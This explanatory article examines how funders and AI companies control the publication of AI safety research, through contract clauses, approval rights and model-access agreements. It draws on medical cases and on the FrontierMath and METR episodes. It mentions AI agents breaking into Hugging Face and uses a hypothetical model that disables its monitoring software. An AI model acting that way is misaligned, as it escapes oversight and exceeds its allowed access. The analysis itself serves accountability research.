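# Donor and sponsor control over the publication of AI safety and governance research

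## Who pays for AI safety research and what payers can ask for

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it consists of testing whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, whether it deceives the people supervising it, and whether its safeguards hold when someone attacks them. AI governance research asks which laws, standards and company rules should apply to such systems. Researchers in both fields get most of their money from AI companies, foundations, wealthy individuals and governments. AI companies also decide who may examine their models before release. Anyone who supplies money or access can ask for something in return, and sometimes they ask for a say in what the researchers publish.

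### The bodies that do the work

University groups are the most familiar kind. A professor wins a grant, the university's research office negotiates the terms, and the group publishes in journals or at conferences. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* of a session on research funding mentions a typical case, in which Schmidt Sciences awarded three of the university's faculty $500,000 for AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences is the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

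Nonprofit institutes outside universities do similar work. Redwood Research develops ways to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and Epoch AI publishes data on where the technology is heading. A few nonprofits specialise in evaluation, testing companies' models and safety measures from outside. These evaluators are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment, put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. It listed every specialised auditing organisation as based in the United States or the United Kingdom, and found little public information about specific audits.

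The leading AI companies have their own safety teams, whose salaries they pay, whose papers they approve, and whose work is on models the companies own. Some governments also run institutes that test models. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources.

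### The payers

AI companies commission and pay for some evaluations of their own models, and they also give through pooled funds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, runs one called the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. One recipient, Apollo Research, also tests the companies' models.

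Foundations and wealthy individuals are hard to separate as funders, since many foundations spend one family's fortune. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it is a grant-making nonprofit but owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

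Governments fund their own institutes, give research grants and buy expert help. They also pool money with companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A grant that appears to come from a government may therefore include company money.

### From gifts to access

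A donor gives money to a research organisation without buying a defined product, while a sponsor pays for a piece of research under an agreement that gives the sponsor something in return. (Universities often use "sponsor" more broadly, for anyone who funds a specified project.) Several funding arrangements fall between a simple gift and a strict contract, and the payer generally has more control the closer the arrangement is to a strict contract.

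Payers can ask for the least when they give an unrestricted gift. The University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO* defines a gift as a transfer made without an exchange. The donor may ask for an acknowledgement but has no rights over publication. Central Washington University doesn't even allow donors to require advance notice of what researchers publish. "General support" grants from foundations to nonprofit institutes are close to unrestricted gifts because the institute decides how to spend the money.

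A project grant pays for a particular piece of work, usually one the researcher proposed. It sets a budget and requires progress reports, and the funder may ask for advance copies of papers. When the term ends, the researcher has to apply again for further funding.

A sponsored research agreement is a negotiated contract, typically between a company and a university, for research that interests both. The company may get an option to license inventions, and it expects to see results early. Sponsors usually get the right to review manuscripts, according to an older guide from the National Academies Press. The University of Wisconsin Oshkosh warns that sponsors of such research often request or require minor publication delays.

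Under a service contract, the payer buys a result. UIDP, an association of American universities and companies, publishes guidance on contracts for testing and other specialised services. This guidance, *Contract Accord 13*, says that such projects generally produce nothing the university intends to publish. That is harmless when a firm rents time on a microscope, but a safety test of an AI model can be done under the same kind of contract, and the public has an interest in the result of that test.

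One organisation can use several of these instruments at once. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI alongside its donations. Before taking on such work, Epoch AI asks whether the output will be public and whether Epoch AI will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It makes exceptions on making the output public, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

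Sponsors tend to get the most control over publication from contracts, less from grants and the least from gifts, but there are exceptions. The University of Oregon keeps full publication rights under all three, and lets a sponsor ask only for acknowledgement and advance copies. An institute without such a rule has to negotiate for the same freedom each time, so the wording of each agreement matters more than whether it is called a gift, grant or contract.

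Some sponsors provide computing credits or model access instead of money. Credits can work much like a gift. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, values a 2026 donation of OpenAI product subscriptions at $120,000 on its *Financial Transparency* page. Access to an unreleased model normally comes through an access agreement, a contract in which the researchers accept confidentiality in exchange for access, and the study cannot go ahead without that access. An institute that loses a grant can look for another donor, but only the company that developed the model can grant access to it. Access therefore belongs at the far end of the scale of sponsor control, even though nobody pays anything.

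METR depends on AI companies for free model access but not for funding. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies (tokens are the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model). Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has named free model access as one of the organisation's conflicting incentives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the more general point that a company controls the terms of an outside evaluation whether it pays for the evaluation or only opts in to it.

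Money and access can also come from different parties in the same study. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, but it controlled the evidence. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of the two, Redwood Research, depends on a foundation, Coefficient Giving, for its funding.

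### What a payer can do to a finding

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the powers a payer may have. A company pays an institute to test whether the company's new model tampers with the software that monitors it. The model switches the software off in 18 of 100 runs, which is a clear failure, and the institute writes this up.

*Pre-publication review* is a right to read and comment on a text before it is published. For example, an institute's draft reports that a company's model failed 18 test runs, and the company's engineers notice that a faulty server setting caused four of the failures. The institute repeats those four runs, the model passes them, and the institute publishes a figure of 14. It could have rejected the comment and published 18.

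An *approval right*, or veto, lets the company stop publication by withholding its consent. The company can keep the 14 failures unpublished even if the test was sound.

A *redaction right* lets the company remove particular information from a text that is still published. The company might remove the exact prompt that triggers the behaviour, which an attacker could reuse. It might also remove the number 14, so readers would learn that the model failed but not how often.

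*Delaying* the report by 60 days may give the company time to repair the flaw. But if the model goes on sale on day 30, customers will use it for a month without knowing about the problem.

*Suppression* means stopping, delaying or altering a finding because it is unwelcome, whatever reason the payer gives. No contract has a suppression clause, but the company can suppress a finding by vetoing the report, redacting it heavily or delaying publication until after the launch. It needs no formal right if the institute's director drops the result in the hope of another contract. A company that vetoes the report because the draft contains customers' passwords is not suppressing a finding. The difference is the motive, which outsiders can rarely observe.

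### How concentrated the money is

Donors have less formal control than sponsors, but a donor who supplies most of a field's money has influence even without a contract clause. Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, keeps the most detailed current list of AI safety funders. The figures below are from its November 1, 2026 edition.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
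|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower total for 2025, $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that figure instead lowers the share only to 69 percent. The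 same post gives $168 million for 2024 and a forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026.

Manifund's count is safer to use than the much lower estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay that puts Coefficient Giving at 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding since 2017. The essay gives the same $336 million figure for both AI safety grants since 2017 and giving to all causes since 2011, which cannot both be right.

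There are many funders, but most are small. Manifund's grants database, which *Announcing Trace* describes, lists more than 700 funders and $2.8 billion in grants going back to 2003. Jack Lewars, a philanthropy adviser, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that the test is whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it withdrew, not how many funders there are. Lewars, who runs an advisory firm and a small fund, acknowledges having an interest in the question. The test still seems a good one, and Epoch AI probably fails it. About 96 percent of the roughly $50 million in donations that Epoch AI itemises with amounts came from Coefficient Giving. METR, by contrast, names well over a dozen supporters, and Coefficient Giving is not among them.

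Funding is also somewhat more concentrated than a count of organisations suggests. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, $29 million of the $63 million in recommended grants came from Moskovitz, who also backs Lightcone Commons. An institute with grants from Coefficient Giving and both of these funders would get much of its budget from his fortune. Few people make the grant decisions. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says a new hire is expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year.

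Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called public distrust of AI manufactured and cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn. The funding figures support the claim that the circle of donors is small, but they are not evidence about where the public's distrust comes from.

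Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's share to fall to about 54 percent in 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation as the second-largest funder. As of November 1, the foundation had still not published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which covers model safety. More company-linked money may follow. According to Stan, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Safety research could gain donors while becoming more dependent on the fortunes of the companies it studies.

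### The comparison with medicine

Medicine is the usual comparison because drug companies have long paid for trials of their own products and gain when the results are favorable. Decades of these trials have left a record of what happens to unfavorable results. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that pharmaceutical research addresses this conflict of interest with required disclosures, independent review boards and competing sources of funding, and it asserts that AI safety has no such safeguards. That goes too far, since METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and Epoch AI lists its funders and clients, though both do so voluntarily.

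Unlike the makers of drugs already on the market, AI companies control access to the product being studied as well as much of the research money. A university with public money can study patients who take a marketed drug without the manufacturer's consent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that outside evaluators need both access to the leading AI models and the developers' permission to assess them. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection like that given to outside cybersecurity testers. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because the developer cannot take back copies already on other people's computers.

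A medical researcher can escape much of a manufacturer's influence by refusing its money, but an AI evaluator who refuses a company's money still has to ask it for access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within a company with access close to an employee's. Within weeks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the companies and the evaluators were disputing the publication of findings.

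## Contract clauses that let a sponsor delay or block publication

A sponsor's power over publication usually comes from several clauses of the research agreement. Some of them don't mention publishing, so a researcher who checks only the "Publication" paragraph can miss a clause that lets the sponsor delay or block a paper. Most of the publicly available contract wording comes from agreements between companies and universities, but agreements for testing unreleased AI models contain many of the same clauses.

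### Notice, review and patents

The publication clause normally begins by requiring researchers to send the sponsor a draft some weeks before they publish. The sponsor's comments are harmless if the researchers can ignore them, but sometimes they can't. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined the paperwork for 42 Danish clinical trials with industry involvement. In 13 of them, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. This effectively gives the sponsor a veto, since it can comment that the main finding should be removed. A duty to revise the draft "to the sponsor's satisfaction" has the same effect, while a duty to consider comments in good faith leaves the decision with the researchers.

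The review window is the time the sponsor has to respond, commonly 30 days. Arizona State University allows up to 30 days, as did the University of California in the 1990s, according to Drummond Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. A model clause from the National Academies Press gives the sponsor 45 days, and Vanderbilt University's *Policy Guidelines for Sponsored Research* let a sponsor ask for up to 90.

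The effect of a missed deadline matters as much as the length of the review period. Under a well-drafted clause, the researchers may publish if the sponsor has not replied by the deadline. If they may publish only "after the sponsor has completed its review", the sponsor can hold the paper indefinitely by never finishing. If the review period runs before publication rather than before submission to a journal, the sponsor can read the draft while the journal's referees do, and the researchers may lose no time. A report that an institute posts on its own website has no journal review for the sponsor's review to overlap with.

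Publishing an invention can destroy the right to patent it, so if the draft describes something patentable, the sponsor may ask for a patent extension, which gives more time to file an application. *Patent Clauses in Industrial Research Agreements*, from NCURA, the American association of university research administrators, contains a sample clause that grants another 60 days, but only if the sponsor asks during the first 30. Vanderbilt University allows up to six more months, so a paper there could wait about nine months. Under National Academies guidance, review and filing together generally take less than 120 days, and shorter periods may suit fast-moving fields.

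A loosely worded extension applies whenever the sponsor believes that a draft might contain an invention, even if the sponsor never files for a patent. A better one ends on the day the patent application is filed. Tests of an AI model's behaviour will rarely produce an invention the sponsor needs to patent, so an institute that runs them can reasonably ask to strike the extension. American universities also have a legal reason to resist long delays. ASU warns that restrictions beyond those it permits may cause it to lose the exemption for fundamental research under export control law and expose it to substantial penalties.

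### What a 150-day wait costs

Suppose an institute finishes a paper on 1 March and sends it to the sponsor the same day, under a contract that allows a 60-day review and a 90-day patent extension. The review ends on 30 April and the extension on 29 July, so the paper waits 150 days even if the sponsor never objects to it. Now suppose the sponsor requests changes at the end of April and the institute sends a new draft on 14 May. If the contract restarts both periods, the wait lasts until 11 October.

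A five-month delay is modest for a drug trial that took three years, but AI results go out of date faster. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25 percent in a demonstration (Fortune, 2025). A paper with the November figures, if delayed by 150 days, would have come out around April 2025, about four months after o3's result had made them obsolete.

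The delay does more harm when the paper is about safety, because customers go without a warning in the meantime. By the end of July the company may have replaced the model, and could then truthfully say that it no longer sells the product the paper describes. Researchers would then have to test the new model and begin another 150-day wait. With a 14-day window and no patent extension, they could have published the original paper on 15 March.

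### Confidential information and approval

Sponsors often have to share secrets for a project to work, and they can reasonably expect researchers not to publish them. UIDP, the association of universities and companies, accepts that a company may require researchers to delete the company's own confidential information from a draft. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Publication and Copyrights* requires the university to remove any trade secret or confidential information before it submits the paper.

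How much a sponsor can keep out of a publication then depends on what counts as confidential. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy, *Openness in Research Publications*, protects data that the sponsor gave the university and marked "confidential", for a stated period. Some contracts also cover whatever the researchers "generate" or "obtain" during the project, which makes their own results the sponsor's confidential information. The two versions below are invented, but each uses the kind of wording found in real agreements.

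| | Weak protection for researchers | Strong protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | All information the Institute receives or generates in connection with the Project. | Only information the Company supplied in writing and marked "confidential". The Institute's measurements, analyses and conclusions are never confidential. |
| What the Company may do | Refuse consent to any disclosure. | List, within 30 days, the passages that reveal marked information. |
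| What the Institute must do | Publish nothing without written consent. | Remove the listed details, but keep the finding and say that it removed something. |
| If the Company doesn't reply | The Institute may not publish. | The Institute may publish on day 31. |
| When the duty ends | No date. | Two years after the Project, or earlier if the information becomes public. |

The hypothetical institute found a model switching off its monitoring software in 14 of 100 runs. Under the weak clause, that figure is secret because the institute generated it during the project. Under the strong clause, the company could not remove the figure, but it could remove a description of how its monitoring software works if it had supplied the description and marked it confidential.

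A few words can give a sponsor the right to approve publication, even if the clause never uses the word "veto". In the University of Texas System's *Publication Concerns and Pitfalls*, the university's lawyers mark up a draft under which the university could publish "at Sponsor's discretion" and the sponsor received manuscripts "for the purposes of approval". A busy professor could easily have read this as an ordinary review clause. The lawyers strike out both phrases, substitute a right "to review and comment", and cut the patent extension from 180 days to 60.

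Some contracts soften an approval right by adding that the sponsor will not withhold consent unreasonably. This gives researchers limited protection, because they may have to go to court to establish what is unreasonable. The contract can also allow refusal on grounds that favour the sponsor. The drug manufacturer Apotex once promised two consultants that it would freely consent to publication unless "patent and other commercial considerations" prevented it, a condition that covers findings that would hurt sales.

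### Clauses about data, names, reputation and termination

A clause on *ownership of data* applies from the moment the researchers record anything. A sponsor that owns the data can stop the researchers from reusing it, sharing it with a journal's referees or passing it to another group that wants to check the result. If the contract also makes the "results" the sponsor's property, the researchers may be free to publish in theory but need the sponsor's permission to use their own measurements. The sponsor owned the data in 19 of the 32 fully industry-sponsored trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues examined, and ownership was unclear in the other 13. A sponsor can get what it legitimately needs from a copy of the data and a licence to use it.

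A *ban on naming the sponsor* usually starts as trademark protection. The company doesn't want a university to imply that the company endorses something, so the researchers need permission for any public use of its name. Unless the contract makes an exception for funding statements, they also need permission to tell readers who paid. The ban doesn't block the paper, but a researcher who believes that readers must know who the sponsor is has to choose between leaving out the name and not publishing.

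A *non-disparagement clause* forbids statements that could damage the sponsor's reputation. An unfavourable result could do that even if it's accurate, so unless the clause exempts research findings, the sponsor can threaten to sue over a paper it had no right to veto. The clause can also still apply after the project ends, and can cover talks, interviews and replies to journalists.

A *termination* clause lets the sponsor withdraw money, materials or access before there is a finding to publish. In 23 of the 42 Danish trials, the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason. Some sponsors can also look at the results while the study is running, which lets a company that can terminate the study do so because the early results are unfavorable. Researchers can limit the damage by agreeing with the sponsor in advance that they may keep and publish whatever they have collected by then, but they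 still lose the data they would have collected later.

### How common the clauses are in medicine

Some of the best-known figures on these clauses come from medical research. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read the protocols, or detailed study plans, of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. The study also examined 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar constraints in 41.

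In 2004, Mello and colleagues (2005) invited 122 American medical schools to take part in a survey about the terms their contract offices would accept, and 107 did. About 85 percent of those said they would not approve a clause that let an industry sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. This seems hard to reconcile with the Danish findings. The results may differ partly because the studies cover different countries, and partly because a contract office's survey answer describes its policy, while a protocol records the terms of an actual trial.

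In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined 647 protocols for clinical trials with industry involvement, approved between 2000 and 2003 by six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 protocols, or 86 percent of those with an agreement and 61 percent of the total, the company could reject or at least review the manuscript.

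The 393 can't be split into vetoes and mere review rights because the wording was so ambiguous that the researchers dropped their plan to count the two separately. If people trained in trial methods often couldn't tell whether a company had a veto, the investigators who signed probably couldn't either. Readers of the resulting articles had even less information. Among 268 published trials whose agreements were accessible, 197 articles didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions.

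Kasenda and colleagues did not ask whether any company had used its rights, so their study measures how often sponsors could interfere but not how often they did. The study is also old. Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied a more recent sample of Danish trials, approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Publication was restricted in 29 of the 32 fully industry-sponsored trials, and the sponsor could delay a paper in half of the whole sample.

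Institutional review of contracts doesn't reliably remove such terms. The 2011 survey *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* included 376 investigators who had signed contracts for industry-funded trials. For 88 percent of them, their institutions had reviewed every contract, yet 56 percent said that all their contracts had restrictive confidentiality clauses, and another 19 percent weren't sure.

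Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for AI research. The closest may be an older sample of university-industry research centres by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which Rennie cites. In that sample, 35 percent of agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication, 53 percent let it delay publication, and 30 percent let it do both.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid study

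In 1987 Flint Laboratories, maker of the leading thyroid drug Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. Flint wanted evidence that Synthroid was better than its competitors. Dong looked like a safe choice because she had published a letter the year before showing that thyroid products varied widely in their content. The study cost the sponsor $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). The contract Dong signed in May 1988 barred anyone from publishing the data without Flint's written consent. She assumed the clause was routine. The university forbade such clauses but had no general system for checking contracts until 1993.

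By the end of 1990 Dong had found that Synthroid and three cheaper products were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It sent Dong scores of objections and complained to the chancellor and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. JAMA sent the paper to five reviewers, accepted it in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995.

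Dong withdrew the paper twelve days before that date. A university lawyer had earlier told her that the consent clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was selling its drug business at the time, and BASF bought it that March for $1.4 billion. Company employees then published the UCSF team's data in a 16-page article that reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit the team. One of the employees was an associate editor of the journal it appeared in.

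The new owner's subsidiary, Knoll, stopped blocking publication in November 1996, after a front-page story in the Wall Street Journal and pressure from the Food and Drug Administration. JAMA printed the paper unchanged in April 1997. Rennie puts the total delay at about seven years, but the consent clause accounts for only the last 27 months or so. Boots caused most of the earlier delay with comments and complaints, which it could make without the clause. Dong and her co-authors estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other products would save $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27 months alone cost patients and insurers up to $800 million.

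Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, said the company had stopped a flawed study that would have put patients at risk. Rennie, who was an editor at JAMA and also worked at UCSF, was hardly neutral, and he conceded that the study was imperfect. Still, Boots probably wouldn't have found so many faults in a study that favoured Synthroid. No court ever ruled on the clause. The university could have asked a judge whether it was enforceable but didn't, so the prospect of a lawsuit was enough to delay publication.

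### Nancy Olivieri and the iron drug

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. Apotex sponsored two of her trials. The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by an independent committee that the Canadian Association of University Teachers set up.

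Olivieri and her colleague Gideon Koren signed the contract for the first trial in April 1993. They had to keep everything they obtained or generated secret during the contract and for a year afterwards, and they could not submit anything for publication without Apotex's written approval. The hospital's ethics board approved a protocol for the same trial that gave Apotex only a right to review manuscripts. The board could have asked for the contract, but it would have had little basis for refusing it, because University of Toronto policy expressly allowed a sponsor with commercial interests to hold back publication for 12 months after a project ended.

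The second trial followed patients who had been taking the drug for years. By August 1995 the response had weakened in 10 of 21 patients, and Olivieri sent Apotex her analysis. The company demanded the raw data and wrote that without them it would have to accept her assessment and end the trial. She supplied the data, and the trial continued. In early 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect, and the chair of the ethics board directed her to inform the patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. On 24 May it ended both trials and warned that she would face legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

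Olivieri's evidence came from the second trial, whose contract had no confidentiality clause. CAUT's committee concluded that Apotex had no contractual basis for its warnings about those data. Olivieri informed her patients, and did so again in February 1997 when she found signs that the drug might worsen liver scarring. But the committee found that Apotex's threats had substantially impeded her on several occasions. A doctors' mutual defence organisation provided her with lawyers for two years, while the hospital and the university gave her no effective help until early 1999.

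Whether Apotex was entitled to silence Olivieri doesn't depend on who was right about deferiprone. The committee reasoned that an investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk has to tell the people taking the drug, even if later studies prove the suspicion wrong. In March 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals announced a ban on clauses that could stop investigators from disclosing risks. By then the committee had seen recent contracts from elsewhere in Canada and from the United States that were more restrictive than Olivieri's.

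### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case involved a ban on naming the sponsor. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch AI to write 300 problems for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the questions and most of the solutions, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got it only ahead of the o3 launch on 20 December, when OpenAI used the FrontierMath score to promote the new model. By then, four versions of the benchmark paper had appeared without mentioning OpenAI.

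More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems. In January 2025, a contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of them did not know OpenAI was paying or would see their work. Epoch AI had told contributors to keep the problems off email and shared online editors. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that the contributors' own non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them.

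Some people who replied to the post thought the secrecy hardly mattered, since AI companies have plenty of other hard problems to train on. Others answered that a company can gain from a private test without training on it. If the company can run the test on every experimental version of a model, it learns which changes work, and its competitors can't do the same. The second argument is stronger, and it explains why a mathematician who wanted to help the public track AI progress might have declined to help OpenAI improve its models.

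Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said, more narrowly, that it could not name OpenAI, but that nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told some of them. The two accounts are compatible if the ban covered only OpenAI's identity and its access to the data. In that case, the contract explains why the public and the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI, but not why some of the mathematicians weren't told that an AI company was the sponsor.

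Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results without OpenAI's approval, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, which made outside checks difficult. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch AI had not yet verified the o3 score and was still preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Its lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. None of this is evidence that OpenAI cheated, but readers in December lacked facts they needed to judge the score.

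Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also wrote to the mathematicians individually. The promises do not address ownership. OpenAI kept ownership of the 300 problems, including the 50 whose solutions it could not see, and commissioned a harder set. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* shows that Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

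## Approval rights in agreements to test unreleased models

Flint, Apotex and OpenAI all paid for the research whose publication they restricted. An AI company can get similar powers over an evaluator that takes none of its money, because the evaluator needs access to the model before its public release and inside information, such as how the company trained the model and what the company's own tests found. Only the company can provide these, and in return, it can require the right to approve whatever the evaluator publishes.

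An evaluator could instead wait for the release and pay for the model like any other customer, but its findings would come too late to affect the launch, and it would still lack the inside information. It would also have no access to the models that companies keep for their own staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which customers could not buy.

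Companies can also refuse access altogether. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. On 9 September, the day the article was published, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different organisation that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. An evaluator bargaining over publication knows that the company can choose another evaluator or none at all.

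Payment plays little part in agreements to test unreleased models. METR, which accepts free tokens but no money from AI companies, charged nothing for an assessment at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Approval rights usually arise from the non-disclosure agreement an evaluator signs to get access to an unreleased model. Nearly everything in the evaluator's report draws on information the agreement covers, so the company asks to check the draft. If the evaluator then needs the company's approval to publish, the company has a veto, even if it only ever uses it to protect secrets.

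### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports in 2025

METR tested GPT-5 before its release and published a report in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text. METR told readers about the review in a "Note on independence". In a reply on LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed:

- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", a list of facts about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm
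- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that the removals had not affected the conclusions or the tone. Sato also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

This is a fair account of what METR intended, but readers could easily have taken its evaluation for an outside check, because OpenAI gave it a section in the GPT-5 system card, the document that describes the model's safety testing. OpenAI's approval of the report matters more if readers treat the report as an inspection. Some of the removals also mattered more than others. Readers can probably do without the exact wording of a checklist, but an outsider could have used the longer reasoning extracts as evidence to examine whether METR had understood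 the model's behaviour correctly.

METR's next review for OpenAI, published in October 2025, contained more criticism, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI used its approval right. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI had tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further, and METR examined the method. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to share its post with OpenAI "for review and approval".

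METR had made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In one of the six, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats a model as seriously dangerous. METR judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed this recommendation. In its draft, METR discussed this by comparing OpenAI's published paper on the tests with an earlier version METR had seen. OpenAI regards the content of pre-release drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, which METR did. METR called this the only material edit and said its conclusions had not changed.

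METR kept the criticism in its post, which still says that OpenAI has internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, that OpenAI did not share them, and that METR hopes outsiders will get to examine them. The removal kept readers from seeing what OpenAI had changed between the draft and the final paper. That change may have been trivial or embarrassing, and OpenAI's reason for the removal would apply in either case.

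OpenAI had also limited the review before METR wrote anything. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations were in scope only if they concerned extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR disclosed these limits, but if an evaluator didn't, readers could not tell from the text that any questions had been excluded.

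Anthropic gave METR more freedom in the same month. It showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risks from Anthropic's models, and METR commented publicly on the redactions. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic wrote that report and METR was reviewing it.

By August 2026 OpenAI had accepted a narrower right in at least one case, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that the investigators revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft.

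### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

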